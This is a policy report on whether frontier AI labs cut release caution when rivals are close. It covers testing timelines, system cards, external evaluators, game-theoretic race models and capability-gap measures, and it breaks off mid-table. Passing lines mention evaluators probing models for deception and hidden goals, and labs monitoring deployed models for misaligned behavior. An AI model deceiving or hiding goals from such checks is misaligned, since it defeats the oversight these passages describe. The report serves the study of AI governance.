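# Do AI labs release models less carefully when rivals are close? Indicators and evidence

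## What release caution is and how a model reaches the public

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. Before releasing a new model, a lab can test it for dangerous abilities, let outsiders test it, withhold its riskier functions and publicly report the results. Laws have begun to require some of these steps, notably in the European Union and California, but labs still decide much of this for themselves. While a lab spends time on safety work, a competitor may launch first.

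Release caution is the time, scrutiny and restriction that a lab applies to a model before and while making it available. The question is whether labs with close rivals test their models for less time, publish safety documents later, restrict access less and involve outsiders less. Answering it requires measures of both closeness and caution. Closeness can be measured as the distance between the labs' best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Caution is harder to measure because nobody outside a lab can observe it directly.

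Five labs matter most in this report. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, makes Gemini. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became known in the field for Llama, a family of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download.

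An external evaluator is a body outside the lab that tests its models. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures what models can do on their own. According to its *Evaluation reports*, it also aims to try out arrangements for third-party testing. It accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and tokens, the units labs use to measure model usage, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Apollo Research, a London organization, looks for deception and hidden goals in models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government and also tests models. Its American counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce.

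### One release from training to system card

Training starts with a long phase in which the model learns from very large amounts of text and other data. A shorter phase, called post-training, then turns it into a usable assistant. Along the way, engineers save versions of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, some of which never reach customers. For example, a "helpful-only" version lacks the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers use it to learn what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

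The end of training would be a natural point from which to measure how long a lab takes to release a model, but labs seldom announce it. Outsiders can sometimes estimate a rough upper limit from a lab's documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1 and gives the models' knowledge cutoff, roughly when their training data end, as June 2026. The rest of training and all testing of the finished models therefore took about three months at most. Outsiders cannot work out from the two dates how much of that time went to safety tests.

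Labs also start testing before a model is finished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes tests on several snapshots. Anthropic based its final judgment on the release candidates and on trends during training. It assessed the risk of biological and chemical weapons through automated tests, probing by experts, and uplift trials, which measure how far a model helps people with a dangerous task. The experts and the trial teams worked with an earlier, helpful-only version. Anthropic did not compare that version directly with the final model, but expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities.

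A lab that works this way could test a model for months and then launch it within days of finishing it. Measuring only the time from the end of training to launch would miss most of that testing. The labs' written policies do not always help identify an earlier starting point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores those policies against set criteria, gives one of them zero for evaluation frequency. That lab promises that it will typically repeat its tests as a model nears or completes training, but it specifies no interval.

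Employees usually get the model before the public does. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI introduced alignment tests (tests of whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits) that could block internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company then restricted internal use for a period before making Astra models more widely available to employees as coding agents. Anthropic likewise reports extensive internal use of Mythos 5 before its release. A long period of internal use may mean that the lab is monitoring the model for problems, or only that its engineers are benefiting from their best tool before anyone else can. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how labs decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on external releases.

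External testing tends to come late in the process and may overlap with internal use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of June 2026, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR reported that it changed no conclusions because of the review, but it warned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that drew on non-public information.

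The access window is the number of days an external evaluator can use a model before release. Days alone are a crude measure of access, so *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates the evaluator's time from the depth of access to the model and the information that comes with it. However long the window, an evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies will miss some things that one with access to the model's internal workings could find. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues point out that a model given to evaluators that early may change so much before release that they have tested something other than what the public receives.

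Then the lab decides whether to launch. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* uses the term "deployment decision protocols" for the rules that determine whether, how and under what conditions a system is released. In the part of its procedure that Anthropic has described, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then determines how the new model affects the company's most recent published risk assessment. The external evaluators' results also inform the launch decision. The public rarely learns the date of that decision or any earlier launch date the lab abandoned.

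The launch itself may take more than a day. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3. OpenAI's plan, described in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, was to give access first to a limited set of organizations, then over the next days to paying ChatGPT users and through the API, the interface developers use to build on a model. This is a staged rollout, a release that begins with a restricted group, a weaker version or a limited set of features and widens later. The model reaches general availability when any ordinary customer can use it.

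Restricted access can also be indefinite. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, filters that detect requests in risky areas such as biology and cybersecurity and stop the model from answering them. Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went only to a small number of vetted partners. If delay is measured as the time until general availability, it would end immediately for Fable 5 and might never end for Mythos 5, although the two share the same weights.

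The last item is the system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's safety tests and safeguards. Some labs call it a model card. The contents vary. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a fair example of a long one, covers training data, internal deployment, biological and cybersecurity capabilities, the model's ability to speed up AI research, and safeguards. Anthropic says it publishes a card with each major release. The documentation lag is the time between a model's first public availability and the publication of its card.

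Labs may revise a card after publishing it. OpenAI published the Astra card on the day the rollout began and revised it on three later dates that month. The revisions corrected results on a health benchmark, explained more fully what the alignment tests could and could not establish, and added appendices on further models and a new product. Anthropic revised its June card twice in 16 days, partly because it had changed a safeguard the card described. A lag of zero days therefore means that a card existed at launch, but readers may find a different version a month later.

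### Where the clocks start and stop

An indicator is an observable quantity used as a proxy for release caution. Most usable indicators are lengths of time between two points on the timeline above.

| Indicator | Clock starts | Clock stops | Reading that suggests more caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing time | First safety test of the model or, failing that, the end of training | Decision to launch | Longer |
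| Access window | First day an external evaluator can use a checkpoint | Release, or an earlier end of access | Longer |
| Documentation lag | First public availability | Publication of the system card | Shorter |
| Length of staged rollout | First access for a restricted outside group | General availability | Longer |
| Announced delay | Release date the lab first gave | Actual release | Longer, if safety is the reason |
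| Written commitments | No clock; the date of each change counts | No clock | Stricter terms |

The measured length of pre-release testing depends on the endpoints chosen. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, reports that METR received a first checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and gave preliminary results on August 1, before the model's public release on August 7. The time from first access to release was 28 days, which matches METR's own statement that it had access four weeks before the release. The time from first access to preliminary results was 22 days, close to the three weeks that METR gave for the evaluation. Both figures are accurate, but comparing the longer one for GPT-5 with a rival model's time to preliminary results would show a difference in caution that came partly from the choice of endpoints.

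Some precautions in making a model available cost money but add no days to any interval in the table. For example, OpenAI runs automated monitoring for misaligned behavior on all work in which customers' copies of Astra use tools, and reports that this takes significant computing power.

### Why caution needs indicators, and what makes a good one

Some of the decisions that make a release more or less careful leave no public trace. A lab may drop a test because the launch date is close, or accept a worrying result that it would have investigated a year earlier. It may also postpone a launch over a problem that it never mentions. Outsiders see only the release dates, published documents and terms of access, and have to infer from these how careful the lab was. An indicator is useful to the extent that outsiders can observe it for most releases, that it is comparable across labs, and that it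 changes when the level of caution changes.

Access windows are especially hard to observe. The compilation by miclchen, made with an AI model's help and spot checks, covers only releases with a published duration, and many models had outside testing of undisclosed length. A lab has more reason to mention four weeks of access than four days, and if labs behave that way, the average of the published windows will be higher than the true average. Release dates and system cards are much easier to observe because anyone can look them up.

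Labs' accounts of their testing are hard to compare when they use the same word for different work. One lab may count testing from the first snapshot and another from the final model. Access also matters, because an evaluator learns more from a week with a helpful-only version and the raw chain of thought than from a week with the public version. Comparing a lab's release with its own earlier ones removes only some of these differences, because labs also change their methods between models.

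The third test, whether the indicator moves with caution, is the hardest to pass. A lab that routinely publishes its system card on launch day will show a documentation lag of zero whether it spent two weeks or two months on testing. Labs can also trade one form of caution for another. Anthropic wrote that it had put the robustness and coverage of Fable 5's classifiers first in order to launch the model sooner, and would improve their precision afterwards. This meant accepting filters that would block some harmless requests. A measure of time alone would record less caution here while a measure of restriction would record more, which is the main reason to follow several indicators together.

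An indicator can also change when caution has not. Suppose a lab finishes training a model in March, completes its safety tests in three weeks, and then holds the model until June because it lacks the chips to serve millions of users. The three months or so between the end of training and release look like great care, but the safety tests would have taken three weeks with any number of chips. The same shortage could slow the training of the lab's next model and let a rival catch up or pull ahead. Chip supply would then be a confounder, a factor that affects both closeness and apparent caution and so can create or hide a link between them.

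## What race models predict about closeness and caution

The expectation that close rivals cut corners on safety comes mainly from game theory, the study of decisions in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Economists and philosophers have built several models of AI development. The models' predictions differ on which labs cut corners, whether more competitors increase the danger, and whether closeness is dangerous. A pattern in the release data could therefore support one model and count against another.

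### A model that trades safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later papers have extended. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins the outcome for everyone, so the risk depends on the winner's precautions and not on the losers'.

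A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If the winner has chosen safety s, the average payoff is therefore s for the winner and (1 − e)s for each loser.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's lead over the runner-up. For AI labs, Δ corresponds to the capability gap, the difference between a lab's best model and its best rival's. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to it, or win by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. The runner-up does better by overtaking if s − Δ exceeds (1 − e)s, which is the same as s exceeding Δ/e. The leader's payoff rises with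 its safety as long as it still wins, so it chooses the highest level that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake. That level is Δ/e when the lead is smaller than e, and 1 when the lead is e or more.

When e = 0.5 and the lead is small, at 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety of 0.3 instead, the runner-up would cut its own safety to just under 0.2 and win, because it would get almost 0.2 from doing so and only 0.15 from losing. With a large lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. Once the lead reaches 0.5, the leader takes every precaution and the risk disappears.

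Under the same payoffs, the runner-up has to stay just behind the leader, at a safety of s − Δ. If it were further behind, the leader could be more careful and still win. The runner-up's safety is therefore 0.1 when the lead is 0.1, and 0.4 when the lead is 0.4. Both teams are less careful in the closer race, and the runner-up is less careful than the leader.

Caution in the model depends on the stakes as well as the size of the gap. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model to study a pledge by AI firms to donate much of any extremely large profits. The winner would keep less, so losing would hurt less, and e would in effect fall. If the pledge halved e to 0.25, a leader with a lead of 0.1 would choose a safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2. The same two labs could therefore be equally close at two different times but more cautious at one of them,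 because the stakes had changed.

A team's lead affects how much safety it chooses only if the teams can see that lead. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety. If each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams choose more safety, whatever their lead. Real labs are closer to the case where teams know each other's capability, because they publish benchmark results and sell access to their models, although each can keep its newest internal model secret.

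Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill counts for more than risk-taking. With e at 0.5 and μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

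In both columns, risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When capabilities are public, extra teams add risk because the top two tend to be closer together: the average lead is a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five. But the leader's level of caution depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so for a given lead, the number of teams further back should make no difference. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

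This model describes one decisive race in which each team chooses its level of safety once. AI labs launch several AI models a year and can revise their precautions after each one. Applying the formula to ordinary releases means assuming that labs treat each launch as a step in the larger race. That is plausible for a flagship model but less so for a cheaper version of an existing one.

### The contest for the prize and the shared hazard

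In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take risks because they want to win and because a disaster would hurt everyone, not just the team that caused it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates these two causes and asks how much each contributes. Each lab in Gan's model decides what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that advances faster is more likely to win it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, but each lab ignores the danger its speed creates for its rivals when it makes this decision.

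Gan combines both forces into a hurdle, which is the reduction in hazard that one more month of delay must bring before a lab will accept the delay. For N labs, the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's values for three labs, the first term, which reflects discounting and the shared hazard, is 0.75 percent a month, and the second, which reflects the contest, is 7.5 percent. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab gains ground on another, and the hurdle drops to r, or 0.25 percent a month.

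The model covers a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Three racing labs complete it in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance. If there is no contest but the labs still share the hazard, they take 55 months, with a 12 percent chance.

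By that comparison, the contest accounts for 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. When Gan removed the forces in the opposite order, the contest's share fell to 39 percent, because each force magnifies the other. The average over the two orders is 65 percent, or 44 percent in a version of the model that starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

These figures come from calibrated scenarios and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research. Gan then set κ so that the labs in the model would choose that share. Only the 69 months is therefore a result of the model, since the 18 months was assumed.

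In Gan's model, labs put more of their computing power into capability research when there are more competitors. With two labs, each puts in 11 percent and they finish in about 28 months. With three, the share is 50 percent. With four or five, it is 95 percent, the most the model allows, and they finish in under 15 months. These results assume that another lab does not by itself add to the industry's hazard. If each lab instead brings its own hazard, the research share may not rise with the number of labs, but the total risk still does in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

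The model keeps safety effort at 5 percent of computing power throughout the race, so it predicts how fast labs move, not how much they test. The matching measure in release data would be the time between a lab's successive models, not the number of days testers had. Gan also ran the model with higher required safety shares. When every lab had to spend 25 percent on safety, the labs sped up their capability research, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54 percent. For similar reasons, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits from September 2026, to leave the speed of the race unchanged.

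Gan's labs are also level with one another in the main results, and they cannot react to a rival's lead, but the prize formula gives a rough idea of what a gap would do. When three labs are level, arriving a month sooner improves a lab's odds of the prize enough to raise its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. If one lab has a one-year head start, the gain is 2.1 percent for that lab and 2.3 percent for each of its two rivals. The pressure to hurry is greatest when the labs are level, but even a year's lead would reduce it only slightly. If Gan's values are anywhere near right, a study comparing a two-month gap with a five-month gap would have trouble finding any difference.

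### When rivals hold back

A shared danger can also restrain competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows this in a model of two firms that can change speed at any time, from a full pause to a full race. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a slower, fixed pace. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

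At low risk, both firms race. At high risk, nonstop racing by both is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which no firm gains by changing course alone). Between these levels, racing and restraint are both equilibria. In one example, the cutoffs between these ranges are hazard rates of 0.5 and 1.0, and the actual rate is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both showed restraint. But a leader that slows down while its rival races on earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it keeps racing, and that small difference is enough to keep the race going.

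In the equilibrium with restraint, the laggard races to catch up, while the leader may go some way past the safety threshold and then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. If the laggard hung back, the leader would find an immediate pause less attractive. A close follower can therefore make the leader more willing to wait, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found.

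The models also differ on whether it helps for rivals to know each other's positions. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), reaches a similar result for firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they use knowledge of a rival's capability to judge how much safety they must give up to win. Firms that can keep adjusting can also use that knowledge to respond to a rival's restraint by showing restraint themselves.

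*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a decision that neither account includes, whether to test a finished product or sell it. Two firms can each deploy an AI system now, or beta test it for a period and deploy later if the results look good. The firm that deploys first wins a larger share of the market. Deployment also shows whether that firm's system is safe, and because the two systems are similar, the rival learns something about its own.

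Competition can lead both firms to release too early, and Choi and colleagues find this more likely when going first brings a larger advantage and when the systems are more alike. Competition can also make a firm wait to learn from its rival's release whether the technology is safe. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the outcome shifts from premature release to this kind of waiting, and at very high risk neither firm deploys early, whether they compete or coordinate. A long delay by a lab with a close rival might therefore mean that it is waiting for the other lab to find the problems.

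### Crowded fields and even contests

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) again treats safety effort as a choice. Firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people, divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If a fixed pool of industry resources is spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win (reported by UChicago Harris, 2026).

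More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. Below that number, extra resources may let each firm spend more on safety as well as speed, according to UChicago Harris. Chip supply, which can also delay launches, might then both put a lab further ahead and make it more careful.

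*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, presents a model with the opposite result. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and the least restricted technology sets the risk for everybody. Players are most reckless when there are only two of them, at least if they value winning much less than they fear a catastrophe. With N players, the gain from loosening restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The gain shrinks because a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins when there are more players.

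Polborn also finds that all players are equally careful within an equilibrium, because a player that is more careful than the most reckless one lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. The most reckless player's preferences determine which levels of care can last.

Older research on patent races bears most directly on closeness, although it does not model safety. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) likewise found that both firms intensify their research if the follower catches up. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg and three co-authors, 1983), firms compete vigorously when they are nearly even but drop out once a rival pulls far enough ahead.

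More research effort reduces caution only if it takes resources away from safety work. That is likely when both use the same engineers and chips, and less likely when a lab can hire more engineers or buy more chips. A lab that has given up on first place may also have no reason to hurry, so it could look careful only because it is far behind.

Laboratory experiments only partly support the patent-race predictions. *Racing with uncertainty*, an experimental paper with the same title as Harris and Vickers's, found that investment mostly did not vary with the gap between rivals as the theory predicts, and that leaders did not invest more than close followers. Kassab and Xie (2025) found results closer to the theory, with participants making the most effort when tied, somewhat less when leading and the least when behind.

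### Why close rivals might take more care

None of these models lets a lab attract customers by being safer. If two assistants are equally good and one leaks a company's data, the company can easily switch to the other. A lab therefore loses more business from a leak when it has a close rival, which gives it a stronger reason to test. The threat of lawsuits adds to that reason if courts make developers pay for the damage.

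*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to frontier AI and concludes that fierce competition should lead labs to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. Some of this investment is hard to distinguish from ordinary work on product quality. But the paper argues that companies neglect catastrophic risks, because these are rare and customers cannot compare labs' records on them. It cites reports that leading labs have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

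Liability might fill some of that gap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that racing firms do not restrain themselves even when the shared catastrophe is existential, but that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment. Choi and colleagues are less optimistic about liability alone, because it can align the industry's joint interest with society's but each firm still gains from going first.

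If both pressures are at work, a lab in a close race would test more for failures that customers notice, such as data leaks and wrong answers, and less for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The total number of testing days might not change.

### Predictions that release data could test

The table shows how a leading lab and a trailing lab would each behave under each account as the capability gap narrows.

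| Account | Leader, as the gap narrows | Laggard, as the gap narrows | More rivals | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, public capabilities | Less safety | Less safety, and less than the leader | No effect if the lead stays the same | Leaders test just as much with a small lead as with a large one |
| Gan | Slightly faster research; no prediction for testing | Slightly faster research; no prediction for testing | Faster research in the main version | Labs develop models no faster when more labs compete |
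| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Readier to pause if risk is high enough; races if risk is low | Races to catch up | Not covered (two firms) | Neither firm ever slows down, although risk is high and both can see each other's progress |
| Choi and colleagues | No separate leader: both firms release early at lower risk and may wait for each other at higher risk | Same as for the leader | Not covered (two firms) | Labs release no earlier when going first brings a larger advantage |
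| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Smaller share of resources for safety | The safety share holds steady or rises as labs enter |
| Polborn | Same restrictions as everyone else | Same restrictions as everyone else | More care, if players fear catastrophe much more than they value winning | Leaders and laggards differ persistently, or restrictions loosen as labs enter |
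| Harris and Vickers | More effort; less caution only if safety work pays for it | More effort, but less than the leader | No clear prediction | Effort does not rise as the gap closes |
| Reputation and liability | More care over failures that customers notice | More care over failures that customers notice | More care of the same kind | Labs test less for such failures when rivals are close |

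## How to measure how close the labs are

Race models represent each team's capability as a single number, so the lead is the difference between two numbers. Real AI systems have scores on dozens of tests of unequal difficulty, and two rivals often have scores on different tests. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines such scores into one scale.

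### How the index works

If one model scores 80 percent on an easy test and another scores 40 percent on a hard one, we can't rank them without knowing how much harder the second test is. Results from models that have taken both tests can show this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Because each judgment depends on the other, Epoch AI estimates capability and difficulty together.

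Epoch AI estimates a capability, C, for each model, and a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for each benchmark. The model's expected score on the benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), an S-shaped curve. The expected score is 50 percent when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and scores climb faster with capability when the slope is higher. Epoch AI chooses the values that bring the expected scores closest to the observed ones. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

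On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 147 should score 35 percent and a model at 150 should score 50 percent. The same three-point gap makes little difference to the score near the top of the curve, where a model at 170 should score 98 percent and a model at 173 should score 99 percent. A test that the best models have nearly mastered is therefore a poor measure of the gap between them. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post that builds a simplified version of the index, estimates that on one very hard mathematics test, a score of 50 percent would determine a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, and a score of 95 percent only to within 4.

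Epoch AI refits the index on 500 resampled versions of its data and publishes a 90 percent interval for each model. In the edition based on data from September 1, 2026, Grok 4 scores 146.9, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. Some results come from the labs, which can pick flattering tests, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls the method an early attempt and says Epoch AI developed it with funding and help from researchers at Google DeepMind, one of the labs it ranks.

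News about which lab is ahead often cites Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. A rating system like the one in chess turns the votes into scores. Epoch AI leaves these ratings out of ECI because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. Voters may reward clear or friendly answers, so a lab whose models write well can rank higher on Arena than on ECI, where programming and mathematics carry a lot of weight.

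Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine tests with weights fixed in advance, a quarter each for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The tests include long business projects, and 5 percent of the total depends on how rarely a model makes things up. Two models that differ only by 20 percentage points on that measure end up one index point apart. A lab whose model does office work well and rarely makes things up could therefore lead on this index while trailing on ECI.

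### From points to months

A gap in points is easier to interpret as time, meaning how long the frontier (the best public model at each date) takes to advance that far. The gap in months is the gap in points divided by the frontier's growth in points per year, times 12. According to Epoch AI, the frontier grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before. In scores Epoch AI published in mid-2026, GPT-5 scored 150.0 and Grok 4, its closest rival at launch, scored 147.1. OpenAI's lead was therefore 2.9 points, or about 2.3 months.

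The growth rate is also an estimate. In its September edition, Epoch AI estimated it at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. At that rate, GPT-5's lead was 2.5 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve and found that separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted later scores best. Several other curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

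The rate for 2026 depends heavily on the start and end dates. On the September scores, the frontier rose 7.4 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 15 points a year. Starting from GPT-5.3 Codex in February instead gives 18 points a year. Measuring from December to September 1 gives only 10, because no model had beaten Fable 5 by then. GPT-5's lead of 2.9 points could therefore equal anywhere from 1.9 to 3.4 months of progress. A handful of launches cannot establish a new trend, and Fable 5's score was within a point of the old trend.

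Autumn 2026 is harder to judge because the scale has shifted. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, lists the record at 174, but it also lists GPT-4 at 122, four points lower than in the September edition. The frontier has risen by roughly 14 points a year since GPT-4 on Globaia's figures, compared with 11 a year between GPT-4 and Fable 5 on the September scale. Better models explain some of the difference, and the new scale may explain the rest. Converting points from a newer edition requires a growth rate from that same edition.

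The rate used to convert a lead from points to months should also fit the period. In August 2023, GPT-4 led Anthropic's best model by 5.1 points. That lead is 4.4 months at 14 points a year, but about 10 months at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for non-reasoning models.

These are months of progress at the frontier, and a particular rival may need longer to catch up. In the September edition, xAI's first model to pass GPT-5's level was Grok 4.20, which came out 194 days after GPT-5. Another way to measure the lead is to look back to when OpenAI itself reached Grok 4's level. It did so with o3 in April 2025, 113 days before it launched GPT-5. OpenAI's lead over xAI in August 2025 was therefore 2.3 months by the trend, 3.7 months measured back to o3, and more than six months measured forward to Grok 4.20. The trend is still the most practical of these measures for comparing many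 releases, because it needs no later data on each rival.

### How long leaders stay on top

Labs can also be considered close when no model leads for long. Epoch AI measured the time between each record-setting model and the next. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days. The median for the leaders since GPT-4 is about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* attributes the shorter leads since then partly to fiercer competition and partly to GPT-4 having been so far ahead when it came out.

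Epoch AI counts a change of leader whenever a model beats the top score, even by a tiny margin. On the September scores, Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. If a new leader's entire uncertainty interval had to be above GPT-4's, GPT-4 would have led until September 2024, 18 months after its launch.

A model's lead can also be short because its own lab replaced it, not because a rival was close. On the September scores, the top model changed 17 times between GPT-4 and Fable 5, and in eight of those cases OpenAI replaced its own model. From April to November 2025, OpenAI led for 216 days with four successive models, none of which stayed on top for more than 61 days.

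### Three definitions of a parity period

A parity period is a time when the leading labs count as level. The usual definition sets a threshold for the capability gap, but overlapping intervals or short leads could also define one. The table applies all three definitions to the last day of each month from January 2025 to August 2026, using the September edition and the best public model from each of the five labs.

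Under the gap test, the labs are level if the leader is less than 2.5 points ahead of its closest rival, which is two months of progress at 15 points a year. Under the overlap test, they are level if the two models' 90 percent intervals overlap. GPT-5 has no interval in this edition because Epoch AI fixes its score at 150, so it is level with a rival if 150 falls inside the rival's interval. Under the tenure test, the labs are level if the leading model loses first place within 60 days of reaching it.

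| Month-end | Leader | Closest rival | Gap in points | Gap test | Overlap test | Tenure test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.5 | No | No | No |
| Feb 2025 | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.9 | Parity | Parity | No |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o1 | 2.0 | Parity | Parity | Parity |
| Apr–May 2025 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4 | Parity | Parity | Parity |
| Jun 2025 | o3-pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 1.7 | Parity | Parity | Parity |
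| Jul 2025 | o3-pro | Grok 4 | 0.6 | Parity | Parity | Parity |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | 3.1 | No | No | No |
| Sep 2025 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1 | No | No | No |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.4 | No | No | Parity |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Pro | 2.8 | No | Parity | Parity |
| Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | Parity | Parity | Parity |
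| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.2 | Parity | Parity | Parity |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6 | No | Parity | Parity |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.8 | No | No | Parity |
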